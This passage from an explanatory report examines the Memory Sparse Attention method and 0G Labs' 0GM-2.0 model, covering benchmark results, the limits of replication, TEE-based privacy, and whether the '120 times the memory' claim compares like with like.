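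Such overlap is common in this field. Gollapudi and colleagues trained their search model partly on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the search models in the RAG systems may have been trained on similar data. The models that wrote the RAG answers, however, had none of MSA's additional training. A fairer test would give the backbone the same question-answering training and then use it in a RAG system. Without that test, the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the memory and how much from the training.

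MSA was trained on question answering in two rounds. After the first, it scored 3.197 on MS MARCO, only a little above the best RAG system. After the second, which used longer contexts and cleaner data, it scored 4.141. On Natural Questions, DuReader and HotpotQA, the second round added less than 0.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on longer contexts helps most with large memory banks. That may be right, since the MS MARCO bank is five times as large as any of the other three. But the cleaner data could also have especially improved answers to MS MARCO questions. Scores after both rounds on TriviaQA, which has an even larger bank, would have helped to show which explanation is right.

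Familiar training data can't fully explain the results, though. The training data also included questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but MSA still scored below the best large systems on both.

### From 16,000 to 100 million tokens

To measure the effect of memory size, Chen and colleagues added more and more irrelevant documents to the MS MARCO memory bank. MSA's score fell 8.8%, from 4.023 at 16,000 tokens to 3.669 at 100 million. The unmodified backbone, which had to read everything in its context window, began to fail at around 128,000 tokens and scored below 1.5 at 512,000.

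This is the only test of MSA beyond 10 million tokens. EverMind-AI lists the 100-million-token version as single-hop, meaning that one document is enough to answer each question. There are no results at that size for multi-hop questions, which need several documents. Those would be harder, because the router would have to find every necessary document among more irrelevant ones. If it found each necessary document 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all three documents for a three-step question only 73% of the time.

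Chen and colleagues also used RULER's "needle" tests, named after the small pieces of information hidden in each text. The eight tasks they chose range from finding one needle to finding several or picking the right one among similar ones. MSA's average accuracy fell from 98.77% at 32,000 tokens to 94.84% at 1 million. These are the results at 1 million tokens:

| Model | Accuracy at 1 million tokens |
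|---|---|
| MSA | 94.84% |
| RL-MemoryAgent-14B, which reads a text in pieces and keeps notes | 92.66% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80.78% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, MSA's backbone | 24.69% |

MSA clearly fixes its backbone's problem with long texts, but its advantage over the note-taking model is only about two percentage points, and the test stops at a hundredth of MSA's maximum memory. A needle is also easier to find than most information in real documents, because the text around it is usually about something else.

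### A harder search test

In July 2026, Gollapudi and colleagues published results for the released model, MSA-4B, on collections with many documents that were similar to the right ones but wrong. They used 400 questions from each of three sets. For most questions, they put the right document in the collection with 24 others that a strong search model had rated as similar to the question. The full collections had up to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 million tokens. The researchers checked whether the first document MSA-4B named was a correct one, and ran the same test on a conventional search model with 0.6 billion parameters.

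| Documents | MS MARCO: MSA / search model | HotpotQA: MSA / search model | Natural Questions: MSA / search model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.8% / 95.5% | 97.0% / 99.0% | 59.7% / 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 42.2% / 52.8% | 90.8% / 92.2% | 36.3% / 62.9% |
| 10,000 (8,607 for Natural Questions) | 16.0% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 79.5% | 18.6% / 39.6% |

MSA's success rate on MS MARCO fell to 16.0% at about the length where it found 94.84% of the needles in RULER. The much smaller search model did better than MSA on all three sets at each of the five sizes tested. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but such a consistent pattern probably isn't. On Natural Questions, the search model was far ahead at every size.

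These percentages probably understate how often MSA finds something useful. Several passages in MS MARCO may answer the same question, but the test accepts only the one marked as correct. An answer based on another passage would fail but could still get a 5 from an LLM judge. This may partly explain why MSA does so much better in EverMind's own tests. The collection is also hard for other models. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that received all the documents in its context window, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same MS MARCO test.

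Still, a long-term memory has to handle near misses. An engineer who spent a year on one billing system would have a history containing hundreds of messages with the same names and technical terms, most of them irrelevant to any given question. For a memory like that, the results of Gollapudi and colleagues are probably a better guide than RULER.

MSA and the search model both found almost nothing on OBLIQ, where the relevant documents share an idea with the question but few of its words. One task, for example, is to find mathematical problems that call for a similar technique. MSA named only about one document per question, although most questions had several relevant ones.

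### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues measured the importance of three parts of the method by removing them one at a time. They used the model from the first round of question-answering training, so the complete version's scores are lower than those above.

| Version | Average | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | DuReader | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.694 | 3.197 | 3.493 | 4.064 | 4.020 |
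| Without Memory Interleave | 3.497 | 3.175 | 3.485 | 4.076 | 3.250 |
| Without the long training in retrieval | 2.537 | 2.267 | 2.448 | 3.144 | 2.289 |
| Without the original text | 2.325 | 2.625 | 2.190 | 2.186 | 2.297 |

Removing the original text lowered scores the most. The model could still select documents and attend to their compressed keys and values, but the system no longer loaded the text of the documents the model named. The average score fell from 3.694 to 2.325 and the DuReader score fell by almost half, so the compressed memory is best seen as an index.

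Even 2.325 may overstate what the compressed memory supplies, because the backbone can answer some of the questions from its original training alone. Chen and colleagues give no score for the model without any memory. But the model was trained to answer with the text in its input, so a version trained to answer from compressed memory alone might do better.

Other research suggests that compression loses exact details. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) gave a model either a written summary of a document or a compressed set of keys and values of matching size. The summary worked better for questions about exact wording and questions that depended on one piece of evidence. The compressed version was more competitive when the answer required several pieces of evidence or did not depend on the wording. That model had learned to compress documents, whereas MSA averages over each chunk.

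Without Memory Interleave, the HotpotQA score fell from 4.020 to 3.250, while the other three scores barely changed. This is expected, since HotpotQA is the only multi-hop set of the four. But RAG with reranking scored 4.022 on the same backbone with a single search, well above 3.250, so MSA needs more than one search to match RAG on HotpotQA.

The long training in retrieval was nearly as important as the original text. Without it, the average fell by 31%. Scores fell most on HotpotQA, which Chen and colleagues attribute to search errors carrying over from one round to the next. A developer therefore can't expect good results from attaching an untrained router to an existing model and training only briefly on question answering.

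None of these tests varied the chunk length of 64 tokens or the limit of 16 documents. Shorter chunks would preserve more detail but take up more storage. A higher limit would let through more of the right documents, but also more irrelevant ones.

The main limitation Chen and colleagues name is difficulty with closely linked evidence spread across several documents. They see Memory Interleave as a promising remedy, but write that it needs a more efficient design that better preserves the relationships between documents. The low MuSiQue score is consistent with this limitation. The method would probably also struggle to trace a code change through many files, but none of the nine sets tests this.

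### Attempts to check and extend the results

EverMind published the method before releasing the code and model needed to test it. On 27 March 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed both as coming soon. The model followed within days, and the benchmark data and scoring scripts are now public. By May, according to the unsigned notes on the released code, outsiders could run the model and repeat the benchmarks, but EverMind had not released the training scripts. In June, EverMind's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed MSA-4B as the company's only model, last updated on 1 April.

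Anyone reproducing the training therefore has to rebuild it from the paper. *MSA × Qwen3.5* began as an attempt to do this on a single GPU, with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and about 0.16 billion tokens of retrieval training, a thousandth of what EverMind used. Its developers tested different learning rates and later moved the method to a newer 4-billion-parameter backbone. The second round of question-answering training, with 64,000 tokens of documents, ran out of memory. The project shows that outsiders can implement the method, but it is too small to confirm EverMind's scores.

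How long a search takes is also an open question. Chen and colleagues calculate how computation grows with the size of the memory but report no response times. In *Clarification on Multi-hop Inference Pipeline, Re-routing Overhead, SFT Details, and Naming Convention*, a list of questions to the developers, a reader asks how long each round takes at 100 million tokens and how that compares with repeated searches in a RAG system. The reader also suggests calling the method "Sparse Retrieval with Attention-based Fusion", because it adds a way of selecting documents but leaves the attention calculation unchanged.

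*MSA Survey* (2026), a critical overview from 20 March, describes the method as a combination of older ideas on a larger scale. Memorizing Transformers, a 2022 design, already stored a model's internal representations of earlier text and retrieved the relevant ones later. The overview's complaint that the code and model were not fully available is largely out of date, but two other criticisms still apply. EverMind's tests don't cover information that changes over time or that only some users may see. The method also has no rules for what to add to the memory, replace or forget, so a developer has to decide when to encode a new or changed document and what to do with the old version. In EverMind's question-answering tests, the system encoded each memory bank in advance, so the results don't measure how well it handles a memory that grows during a conversation.

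## What 0G Labs built on that method

EverMind's system encoded each memory bank before anyone asked a question. 0G Labs adapted the method for conversations in Conversational Memory Sparse Attention (CMSA). According to Riley, CMSA's memory grows as a conversation progresses, and the model determines when to consult it. 0G Labs also rebuilt the method in a larger model, with 35 billion parameters instead of EverMind's 4 billion.

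A short entry in 0G's *模型* ("Models"), the catalogue for Private Computer, adds practical details. The limit of 120 million tokens applies to each account. The model can recall earlier sessions, and it quotes the original messages instead of a summary. Each request has a context window of 262,144 tokens, and an answer can be up to about 65,000 tokens long. In the same entry, 0G claims first place on all ten of its long-context benchmarks. This claim matches Riley's account of the comparisons with the original MSA and with four models in a similar resource class. Against three of the strongest models, however, 0GM-2.0 led on only seven.

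The entry also describes the history as stored "inside the model", but each account's history is almost certainly separate data that the system loads when the customer returns, because all customers share the model's parameters. If CMSA follows MSA, this data consists of averaged keys, values and routing keys, plus the original text. The quotations suggest that the text is stored, since an average over 64 tokens is too coarse to reproduce a sentence. CMSA may also work alongside an ordinary search system, since Riley says the model draws on its own memory "rather than relying solely on external retrieval".

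MSA searches for every question, and the model only selects which documents to load and when to stop. 0G Labs changed this by also letting the model determine when to search. Many messages in a conversation, such as "Thanks" or "Make it shorter", need no search, and skipping it saves a pass through the whole index.

The model may not notice that something is missing. Suppose an engineer asked months ago that nobody restart the billing database during office hours, and now writes "Restart the billing database". The new request looks complete, so the model may go ahead without searching. Training would have to include requests like this one, and others where searching is a waste of time. Benchmarks such as MuSiQue and TriviaQA, two of the ten that 0G Labs used, hardly test this, because every item is a question that obviously calls for looking something up.

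### Adding to a memory during a conversation

Anyone building a memory that keeps growing has to decide when to encode new messages, how to group them into documents, and what to do when a later message corrects an earlier one. Neither Riley's article nor the catalogue entry explains how CMSA handles any of these problems. But MSA's design narrows the options, and 0GMem, an earlier add-on memory from 0G Foundation, shows how developers in the same group of organizations handled two of them.

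The timing is the easiest part to get right. A model already computes keys and values for each new message, but these depend on the conversation before it, so they can't go straight into a memory that encodes each document separately. The system has to process the message a second time. This takes little compute, about 125,000 comparisons per layer for a 500-token message, and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. Because the context window holds a long stretch of recent conversation as ordinary text, the system can wait to encode a message until just before it drops out of the window or the session ends.

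CMSA could instead keep the keys and values from the conversation itself, which would preserve what words like "it" refer to. But the stored version of one message would then depend on other messages, which the user might later want to correct or delete.

0GMem groups messages by having a language model divide the conversation by topic every 100 messages. The same approach could work for MSA, but it would require an extra model call each time. A simpler way would be to keep one document open and add messages until it reaches a set length. Since each token attends only to earlier tokens in its document, adding a message doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The system would only need to encode the new tokens and update the averages for the last, partly filled chunk.

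Corrections are harder to handle because MSA discards the order of the documents. The developers could write a date at the top of each one, which would help whenever the model loads both the old message and the correction. But if the router finds the June message that puts Heron on rack B4 and misses a September message that reports a move, nothing in the loaded text shows that the June message is out of date. 0GMem does more of this when text comes in, by working out the dates of events and tracking contradictions. Quoting the original messages, as 0GM-2.0 does, makes an answer easier to check, but doesn't show whether a later message corrected them.

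0GMem answered only 61 of 96 multi-hop questions correctly (63.5%), compared with 82% to 96% in the other four categories. That weakness may have been a reason to try something new. 0G Labs now advertises connecting scattered facts, which multi-hop questions require, as the strength of 0GM-2.0, although neither Riley nor 0G links the two projects.

Because the memory belongs to an account and works across sessions, the system also needs a way to keep unrelated matters separate. A consultant with two clients would not want details from one to turn up in work for the other. The memory will also fill up eventually, and the system must then drop something or stop recording.

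Most users are probably a long way from that point. Pulse 2.0's *0G Private Computer Passes 250 Billion Tokens* reports that Private Computer handled more than 250 billion tokens for 15,000 users in its first four months. That is about 17 million tokens per user, so an average user would take about two years to reach 120 million even if every token were new. Many aren't, because chat applications resend earlier messages. A coding agent that reads several large codebases could fill the memory much sooner.

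### From 0GM-1.0 to 0GM-2.0

0G Labs made 0GM-1.0, its model from May, by further training (fine-tuning) Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. The company aimed this training at coding and the use of software tools, according to its *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (2026).

The model has a mixture-of-experts design. It contains 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and for each token it uses one shared expert and eight others that it selects. Only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token, which is what "A3B" in the name means. It runs about as fast as a small model, but the computer still has to hold all 35 billion parameters.

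0G Labs published four scores for 0GM-1.0 beside those of its base:

| Test | What it asks | 0GM-1.0 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 77.62% | 75.75% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics for school students | 83.33% | 70.00% |
| GSM-8K | Word problems at primary-school level | 96.82% | 96.74% |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics problems | 95.80% | 95.60% |

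The largest gain in percentage points was on AIME, where 0GM-1.0 solved 25 problems and its base 21, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference could easily be luck. On GSM-8K (1,319 questions) and MATH-500 (500 questions), the two models are one question apart. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, 0GM-1.0 answered about 225 more correctly, and that gain is probably real if both models took the test under the same conditions. None of the four tests measures coding, tool use or work with long texts, which were the purpose of the extra training. 0G Labs promised coding benchmarks with the next release, but Riley's article on 0GM-2.0 reports only memory benchmarks.

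Neither Riley nor 0G names the base of 0GM-2.0. The most likely candidate is the same Qwen model, perhaps by way of 0GM-1.0. All three models have 35 billion parameters and a native window of 262,144 tokens, and both 0GM models reason before answering unless the user turns this off. A newer base seems less likely, since the catalogue lists a native window of 1 million tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, a more recent model of similar size. But the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also has the same size and window, so the match isn't proof. 0GM-2.0 accepts only text, whereas 0GM-1.0 also accepts images, and the maximum answer length has doubled from 32,768 tokens, but a developer could make both changes without switching bases.

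If the base is the same, 0GM-2.0 would use only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, while EverMind's model uses all 4 billion of its parameters. 0GM-2.0 would have far more room for knowledge, but it would not do more computation per token.

The base model also affects how much MSA has to store. The catalogue describes another model in the same series, Qwen3.6-Plus, as using "hybrid linear attention". Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size, so a layer that uses it keeps no separate keys and values for MSA to reuse. If the 35-billion-parameter model also mixes linear and ordinary attention layers, MSA can work only in the ordinary ones. With 10 such layers instead of the 18 that EverMind used, and everything else the same, the routing keys for 120 million tokens would take 38 GB instead of 69 GB. MSA would also have fewer layers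 in which to search for the right documents.

The model and its index would probably fit on ordinary server hardware. 0G Labs notes that 0GM-1.0 takes up about 18 GB at 4 bits per parameter. On a machine with two 80 GB GPUs, each GPU could hold a full copy of a model that size and half of the 69 GB of routing keys, which is about 53 GB per GPU.

### A blockchain company that trains models

0G Labs (short for Zero Gravity Labs) was founded in 2023. Most of its early work was on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many independent computers maintain. It now also offers a storage network and a marketplace for computing power, and describes itself as a "Frontier Superintelligence Lab". The 0G network launched in September 2025 with more than 100 partners, according to 0G's *The ØG Newsroom*.

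The company raised $35 million in March 2024 and another $40 million that November. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lists these as sales of 0G's own digital coin, with 140 million coins sold at 25 cents each in the first and 80 million at 50 cents each in the second. The separate 0G Foundation raised over $60 million more by selling licences to run computers on the network, bringing the total to about $135 million. In November 2024, the company's newsroom announced a larger figure of $290 million, which apparently combines the $40 million round with a $250 million commitment from investors to buy coins. A commitment is not the same as money received, and BriefGlance's *0G Labs Quietly Trained Largest Decentralized AI Model in 2025* lists it separately.

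Before the 0GM models, 0G Labs worked on training large models over slow networks. The GPUs that train a model normally sit in one data center because they have to exchange parameter adjustments after every step. For a 107-billion-parameter model, one full set of adjustments at 2 bytes each is 214 GB. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost half an hour, and training takes many thousands of steps.

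DiLoCoX, which the company developed with China Mobile, reduces this traffic. BriefGlance reports that 0G Labs used it to train a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with 357 times the communication efficiency of standard methods. If that means 357 times less data, the half-hour exchange would shrink to about five seconds. When BriefGlance published its report, the company was training the model again in public and had promised to release it openly.

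This work is relevant to where 0G Labs trains its models, not to memory. 0GM-1.0 was trained on 0G Compute, the company's GPU marketplace. 0G Labs says both "pre-training and post-training" took place there, but Alibaba had already done the original pre-training of Qwen, so 0G Labs can only have trained it further. Neither Riley nor 0G connects DiLoCoX with 0GM-2.0.

### Private Computer and the stored conversations

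0G Labs designed Private Computer to keep even the owner of the machine from reading customers' text. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed areas of a computer's hardware. The processor encrypts the memory of any program that runs there, so anyone else with access to the machine sees only scrambled data. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer's software can check this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, to confirm which program is running before it sends anything. The attestation doesn't guarantee that the program's answers are correct, and a flaw in the chip would make the attestation unreliable.

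The protection varies by model. 0G sorts the models on Private Computer into three trust tiers and lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models under "Standard Routing". OpenAI doesn't release the parameters of these models, so a customer's text has to leave 0G's sealed hardware. 0GM-1.0 is in the private tier, but according to 0G Foundation's page for the model, developers who want to restrict requests to sealed machines have to turn that setting on. They can also tie an access key to one tier, according to 0G Foundation's API reference. 0G Labs told developers in May that every response came with an attestation automatically, but Pulse 2.0's figures of 15 million attestations for 17 million requests would leave about one request in eight without one. The catalogue entry gives no tier for 0GM-2.0, though as an in-house model it could run in sealed hardware as 0GM-1.0 does.

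A sealed area protects data only while a program is using it. Between sessions, a memory that lasts for months has to be kept in ordinary storage, where it needs encryption, and whoever holds the key can read it. In March 2026, 0G promoted another model, GLM-5, as having "zero data logging". The same promise could not apply to 0GM-2.0 without some qualification, because that model has to keep what users write.

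0G says conversations in 0G App, a separate chat service from April, go to the company's storage network, "where only you hold the key". The same arrangement might work for 0GM-2.0, but neither Riley nor the catalogue entry identifies where the memory is stored or who controls the key.

The size of the memory would make such a design awkward. The text of 120 million tokens takes up only about half a gigabyte, but the complete memory bank in the illustration based on EverMind's model takes up 207 GB. At the 2 GB per second that 0G advertises for its storage network, loading the routing keys alone would take about 35 seconds, and loading everything would take almost two minutes. The routing keys for a memory of 1 million tokens would load in under a second. The system could instead store only the text and encode it again at each login, but it would then have to process up to 120 million tokens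 before the first answer.

Riley gives no price for 0GM-2.0. 0G Foundation lists 0GM-1.0 at $0.16 per million input tokens and $0.96 per million output tokens, with a discount that halves both. At the full input rate, processing 120 million tokens once would cost $19.20. A fair price for 0GM-2.0 would also have to cover storage, which costs money even when the customer isn't using the model.

It is also unclear what licence 0GM-2.0 has, since neither Riley nor the catalogue entry gives one. Its absence from the catalogue means little, because the entry for 0GM-1.0 doesn't mention a licence either, and that model has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download it, change it and use it commercially. With an open licence and the software that manages the memory, a company could keep its history on its own machines, and outside researchers could repeat 0G Labs' tests.

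If CMSA encodes documents separately, as MSA does, deletion should be technically simple. The system can remove a document's text, keys, values and routing keys, and no trace of it remains in the stored versions of other documents. If CMSA instead keeps keys and values from the running conversation, those of later messages may carry some information from a deleted message, and the system would have to encode the later messages again. 0GMem has a command that clears all stored memories. The catalogue entry for 0GM-2.0 lists no equivalent and doesn't give how long 0G keeps a closed account's history.

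## What "120 times the memory" compares

The headline claim that 0GM-2.0 has 120 times the memory of leading models comes from dividing the 120 million tokens it can draw on by the 1 million they can take in.

Even if both numbers are right, dividing one by the other doesn't support the conclusion, because they measure different things. 120 million tokens is the size of a memory bank that the model can search, while 1 million tokens is the size of a context window, which a model can read all at once.

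### Comparing like with like

Besides its memory, 0GM-2.0 has a context window, which 0G's catalogue lists as 262,144 tokens. The leading models' context windows are almost four times as large.

A comparison of memory banks has no fixed result, because a developer can connect a leading model, which has no memory bank, to a RAG system with as large a store as the developer is willing to pay for. 0G Labs connected the rival models to a retrieval system in its own tests, so even there they were not limited to 1 million tokens. Some products now include this kind of search. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it added an experimental feature to its coding agent, Codex. The feature lets the model keep notes when its window fills up and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

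0GM-2.0 also uses much less than 120 million tokens of text at any one moment. Suppose it works like the original MSA and has a history of 120,000 separate documents of 1,000 tokens each. Each layer that uses the memory then selects 16 documents, or 0.013% of the history, in compressed form. If all 18 such layers in EverMind's model selected different documents, the total would be 288, or 0.24%. A window of 1 million tokens holds the full text of 0.83% of the same history.

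So a leading model can read more of the history at once than 0GM-2.0 can. The advantage of 0GM-2.0 is that its router scores all 120,000 entries before it selects any, while a window without a search system contains whatever the application last put there, usually the most recent messages. The 120 million figure therefore fairly describes how much 0GM-2.0 can search without a separate system, but it is a poor measure of how much the model can take into account in one answer.

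### Three questions about one history

How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose the 120,000 entries are a software team's messages and notes, and an engineer wants to know three things:

- **One stated fact.** Which port does the Heron database use? A single entry gives the answer.
- **A chain of three facts.** Who approves access to the rack that holds billing's database? One entry says that billing uses Heron, another that Heron is on rack B4, and another that Marta approves access to rack B4.
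- **A count.** How many times has the launch deadline changed? There are 400 entries that each record one change.

| | One fact | Chain of three facts | Count across 400 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA's design | One search | Up to three rounds of searching | 25 rounds, if each loads 16 entries |
| 1-million-token window alone | Only if the entry is in the window | Only if all three entries are in the window | Only if all 400 entries are in the window |
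| 1-million-token window with RAG | One search | Repeated searches | Only if the search returns all 400 entries |

Selecting 16 documents is enough to find the port number, provided the router ranks the right entry among them. EverMind tested only this kind of question at 100 million tokens. An ordinary RAG system should do about as well, since the question and the entry probably share the words "Heron" and "port".

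Following the chain takes repeated searches, in MSA or in a RAG system, because the entry about Marta mentions neither billing nor Heron. A window without a search system would almost certainly fail. If the three entries are placed randomly in the history, each has a 1 in 120 chance of being in the window, and the chance that all three are is about 1 in 1.7 million. The real odds are better because people ask more often about recent events, but they are still poor for events from a year ago.

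The count is different because no single entry contains the answer. The model has to find all 400 changes without knowing how many there are, so it can't tell when to stop. Many other entries will mention the deadline without changing it, and these will also score well in the search. If the system finds 95% of the changes and nothing else, it will report 380, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer alone that it was wrong.

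The 400 entries add up to 400,000 tokens, which fit easily into a window of 1 million but not into 0GM-2.0's window of 262,144. MSA adds the text of each round to the input, so the window would be full after about 16 of the 25 rounds. The system would then have to keep a running total and discard the text it had already counted. A leading model with a RAG system that returns hundreds of entries could read them all together.

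The safest method is to go through the whole history in pieces and keep a tally, which means filling a 1-million-token window 120 times. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an input price of $8 per million tokens, so a single question would cost $960.

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of this kind, though not with MSA. One example is how many companies in a set of financial reports took in more cash from financing than from operations. The researchers, at Alibaba, extracted the figures from each document into a table and had a program compute the correct answers. They then gave the original documents to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in three ways: all at once, in pieces while the model kept notes of limited length, and through a RAG system.

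| Size of the collection | Everything in the window | In pieces, with notes | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 80.19% | 67.58% | 55.85% |
| 1 million tokens | 50.73% | 44.95% | 17.38% |
| 4 million tokens | Too long | 22.14% | 2.43% |
| 10 million tokens | Too long | 11.13% | 1.20% |

At 10 million tokens, the RAG system returned fewer passages than there were documents, so it couldn't answer accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better in the first two columns. A better model would help much less in the last column, because it can't count documents that the search never returned. MSA has the same weakness in any single round, and neither EverMind nor 0G Labs has reported how well repeated rounds make up for it on questions like these.

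### How well leading models use a million tokens

At the start of 2026, some leading models accepted 1 million tokens but could find little in a text of that length. This was a good argument for a figure even higher than 120.

In the eight-needle version of MRCR, a common test, the model reads a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. This is harder than finding one odd sentence, because the model has to tell similar passages apart and keep track of their order. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3% at 1 million tokens in Google's evaluation, according to the trade magazine Research & Development World. In March, the survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at the same length and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

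Six months later, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in that range, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on texts half as long. It gave no scores for Claude or Gemini. Willison said OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the persistent problems with long contexts. The best context windows now work almost to their full length, at least for finding and distinguishing passages.

Other uses of a long text are harder, and the available results are for older models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. A typical model's overall score was 24.3% lower when averaged over the full range than when averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

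Performance at 1 million tokens also varied by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 84.96 to 49.67, but it still scored 98.32 on learning a classification task from examples in the text.

Part of the average loss arose because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text longer than a model's window, so the model never received some of the evidence. That probably explains much of the drop in GPT-5.2's retrieval score from 88.21 to 47.31. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists its window as only 256,000 tokens. The typical loss should be smaller than 24.3% for models that accept 1 million tokens.

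Factors other than length also make long-context tasks difficult. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, well within the windows of the strongest models. Several models did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but all of them did much worse on harder versions. The tests capped most answers at 16,000 tokens, which may have cut short the reasoning that a hard task requires.

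The 120-million-token figure, like the 1-million-token figure, doesn't measure how much of the text a model will actually use. A model can have a document in its memory bank and still fail to find it, as MSA-4B often did when Gollapudi and colleagues filled its memory with similar-looking passages.

### Retrieval under another name?

Riley describes the memory of 0GM-2.0 as "built-in" and contrasts it with external retrieval. If the two are fundamentally different, it might not be fair to compare 0GM-2.0's memory with a RAG system's unlimited store. The published details are all about MSA, and CMSA could work differently.

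The best argument that MSA really differs from RAG is how it learns to search. Developers usually train a RAG system's search model separately from the model that writes the answer. The search model learns to measure general similarity, which may not match what helps the other model answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this separation limits how well RAG can work. MSA trains the router and the language model together, so training can change how the model represents a document to make that document easier to find.

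This could be especially useful in conversation. Suppose the engineer has been discussing Heron and then asks, "Is it still down?" A simple RAG system turns only those four words into a vector, which contains nothing about Heron. In MSA, the question passes through 18 layers before the first search. Those layers can draw on earlier messages in the window, so the search can use the fact that "it" refers to Heron. RAG developers get a similar result by having a model rewrite the question first, but that adds a step that can introduce errors.

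Chen and colleagues also point to an intermediate design, Memory³, which stores documents as keys and values, as MSA does, but finds them with a separate search model. By their account, the essential difference between MSA and RAG is how they select documents, since Memory³ also stores them in the model's own format.

However, MSA follows nearly the same steps as RAG. Both systems score stored material against the question, take a fixed number of the best matches and put the original text into the context window. EverMind's own tests showed that MSA's answers depend heavily on that last step.

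Two of the advantages that Chen and colleagues claim for MSA are also weaker than they sound. They write that it does away with settings such as how many documents to retrieve, but the router's limit of 16 is such a setting, even though the model decides how many documents to load as text. They also call the method "end-to-end trainable", which normally means that training can use errors in the final answer to correct every part of the system. MSA can't use them to correct the choice of documents, so the router needs separate guidance in training, much like an ordinary search model.

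On balance, MSA is a form of retrieval in which the language model does its own searching. The search can fairly be called "built-in", but the word is misleading for the memory, which consists of separate files that the system loads for each account. The design may well choose better documents than a separate search model would, particularly in conversations. Researchers could test this by keeping the same trained model and its repeated rounds, replacing only the router with an ordinary search model, and comparing the answers. Chen and colleagues did not include this test, though a small separate search model outperformed MSA in tests by Gollapudi and colleagues.

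If MSA is retrieval, the size of its store is not much of an advantage over RAG. The important comparison is how often each finds the right documents.

### Tracing a change through a codebase

0G Labs promotes 0GM-2.0's ability to connect scattered facts as a benefit for coding agents. At ten tokens per line, the rate Magic AI used, 120 million tokens hold 12 million lines of code. A window of 1 million tokens holds 100,000 lines, and 0GM-2.0's own window holds about 26,000. The 200,000-token codebase that 0G Labs used as an example in May would fit entirely in that window, without a memory bank. The bank becomes useful for larger codebases, and many commercial projects are much larger.

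Suppose a developer changes a function called get_price to return cents instead of euros. Forty files call the function, and each needs a correction. One of them saves an invoice total to a database, and a tax report elsewhere in the codebase reads that total. The report needs a correction too, although its code never mentions get_price.

This combines the difficulties of the chain and the count, because the agent has to follow connections from file to file and find every affected file. If it finds 95 of 100, the other five will treat cents as euros, and a customer may get a bill 100 times too high.

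MSA is poorly suited to this because it encodes each file separately, so the stored version of the tax report contains nothing about where the invoice total comes from. The model can find the connection only by loading the file that saves the total and then searching for files that read it. Each round of searching can turn up more files than the last, while the router's limit stays at 16 per layer. At 2,000 tokens per file, the text of 100 files would take up 200,000 tokens, most of 0GM-2.0's window. EverMind's researchers also acknowledge that their method is weak when closely linked evidence is spread across several documents.

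A coding agent has better tools for much of this work. A text search lists every file that contains the name get_price and takes seconds even in a large codebase. Programming tools can also follow many of the connections between functions. These tools are exact, whereas MSA's router ranks files by similarity and can miss a name that appears only once. The tax report is harder to find this way because it is connected through a database, but an agent that reads the invoice code can then search for the name of the database field.

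Results on question answering are weak evidence of coding ability. Huang and colleagues ranked 26 models on different abilities at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The correlation between the retrieval and code rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. A model that is good at finding passages is therefore little more likely than another to be good with a large codebase. None of the 0GM-2.0 benchmarks that Riley names involves code.

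The same study gives some support to simply reading the code, because many models' scores fell less on code than on retrieval as inputs got longer. A leading model can fit a project of up to 100,000 lines in its context window and compare the files directly.

0GM-2.0's memory is likely to be more useful for information that isn't in the codebase. Suppose someone wrote in a message last year that the finance department copies prices into a spreadsheet and expects them in euros. No search of the code would find that, and the message would no longer be in an ordinary context window. An agent that recalled it before changing get_price could prevent an expensive mistake, and it would only need to find that one entry.

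## How 0GM-2.0 compared with other models

0G Labs ran its own tests of 0GM-2.0 against nine models from other companies and against the original MSA. It used ten sets of questions, and Riley gives the results by group:

| Compared with | Tests 0GM-2.0 won | Tests it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | TriviaQA, NarrativeQA, PopQA |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra | 9 of 10 | TriviaQA |
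| Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, MiMo 2.6 Flash | 10 of 10 | None |
| Original MSA (4 billion parameters) | 10 of 10 | None |

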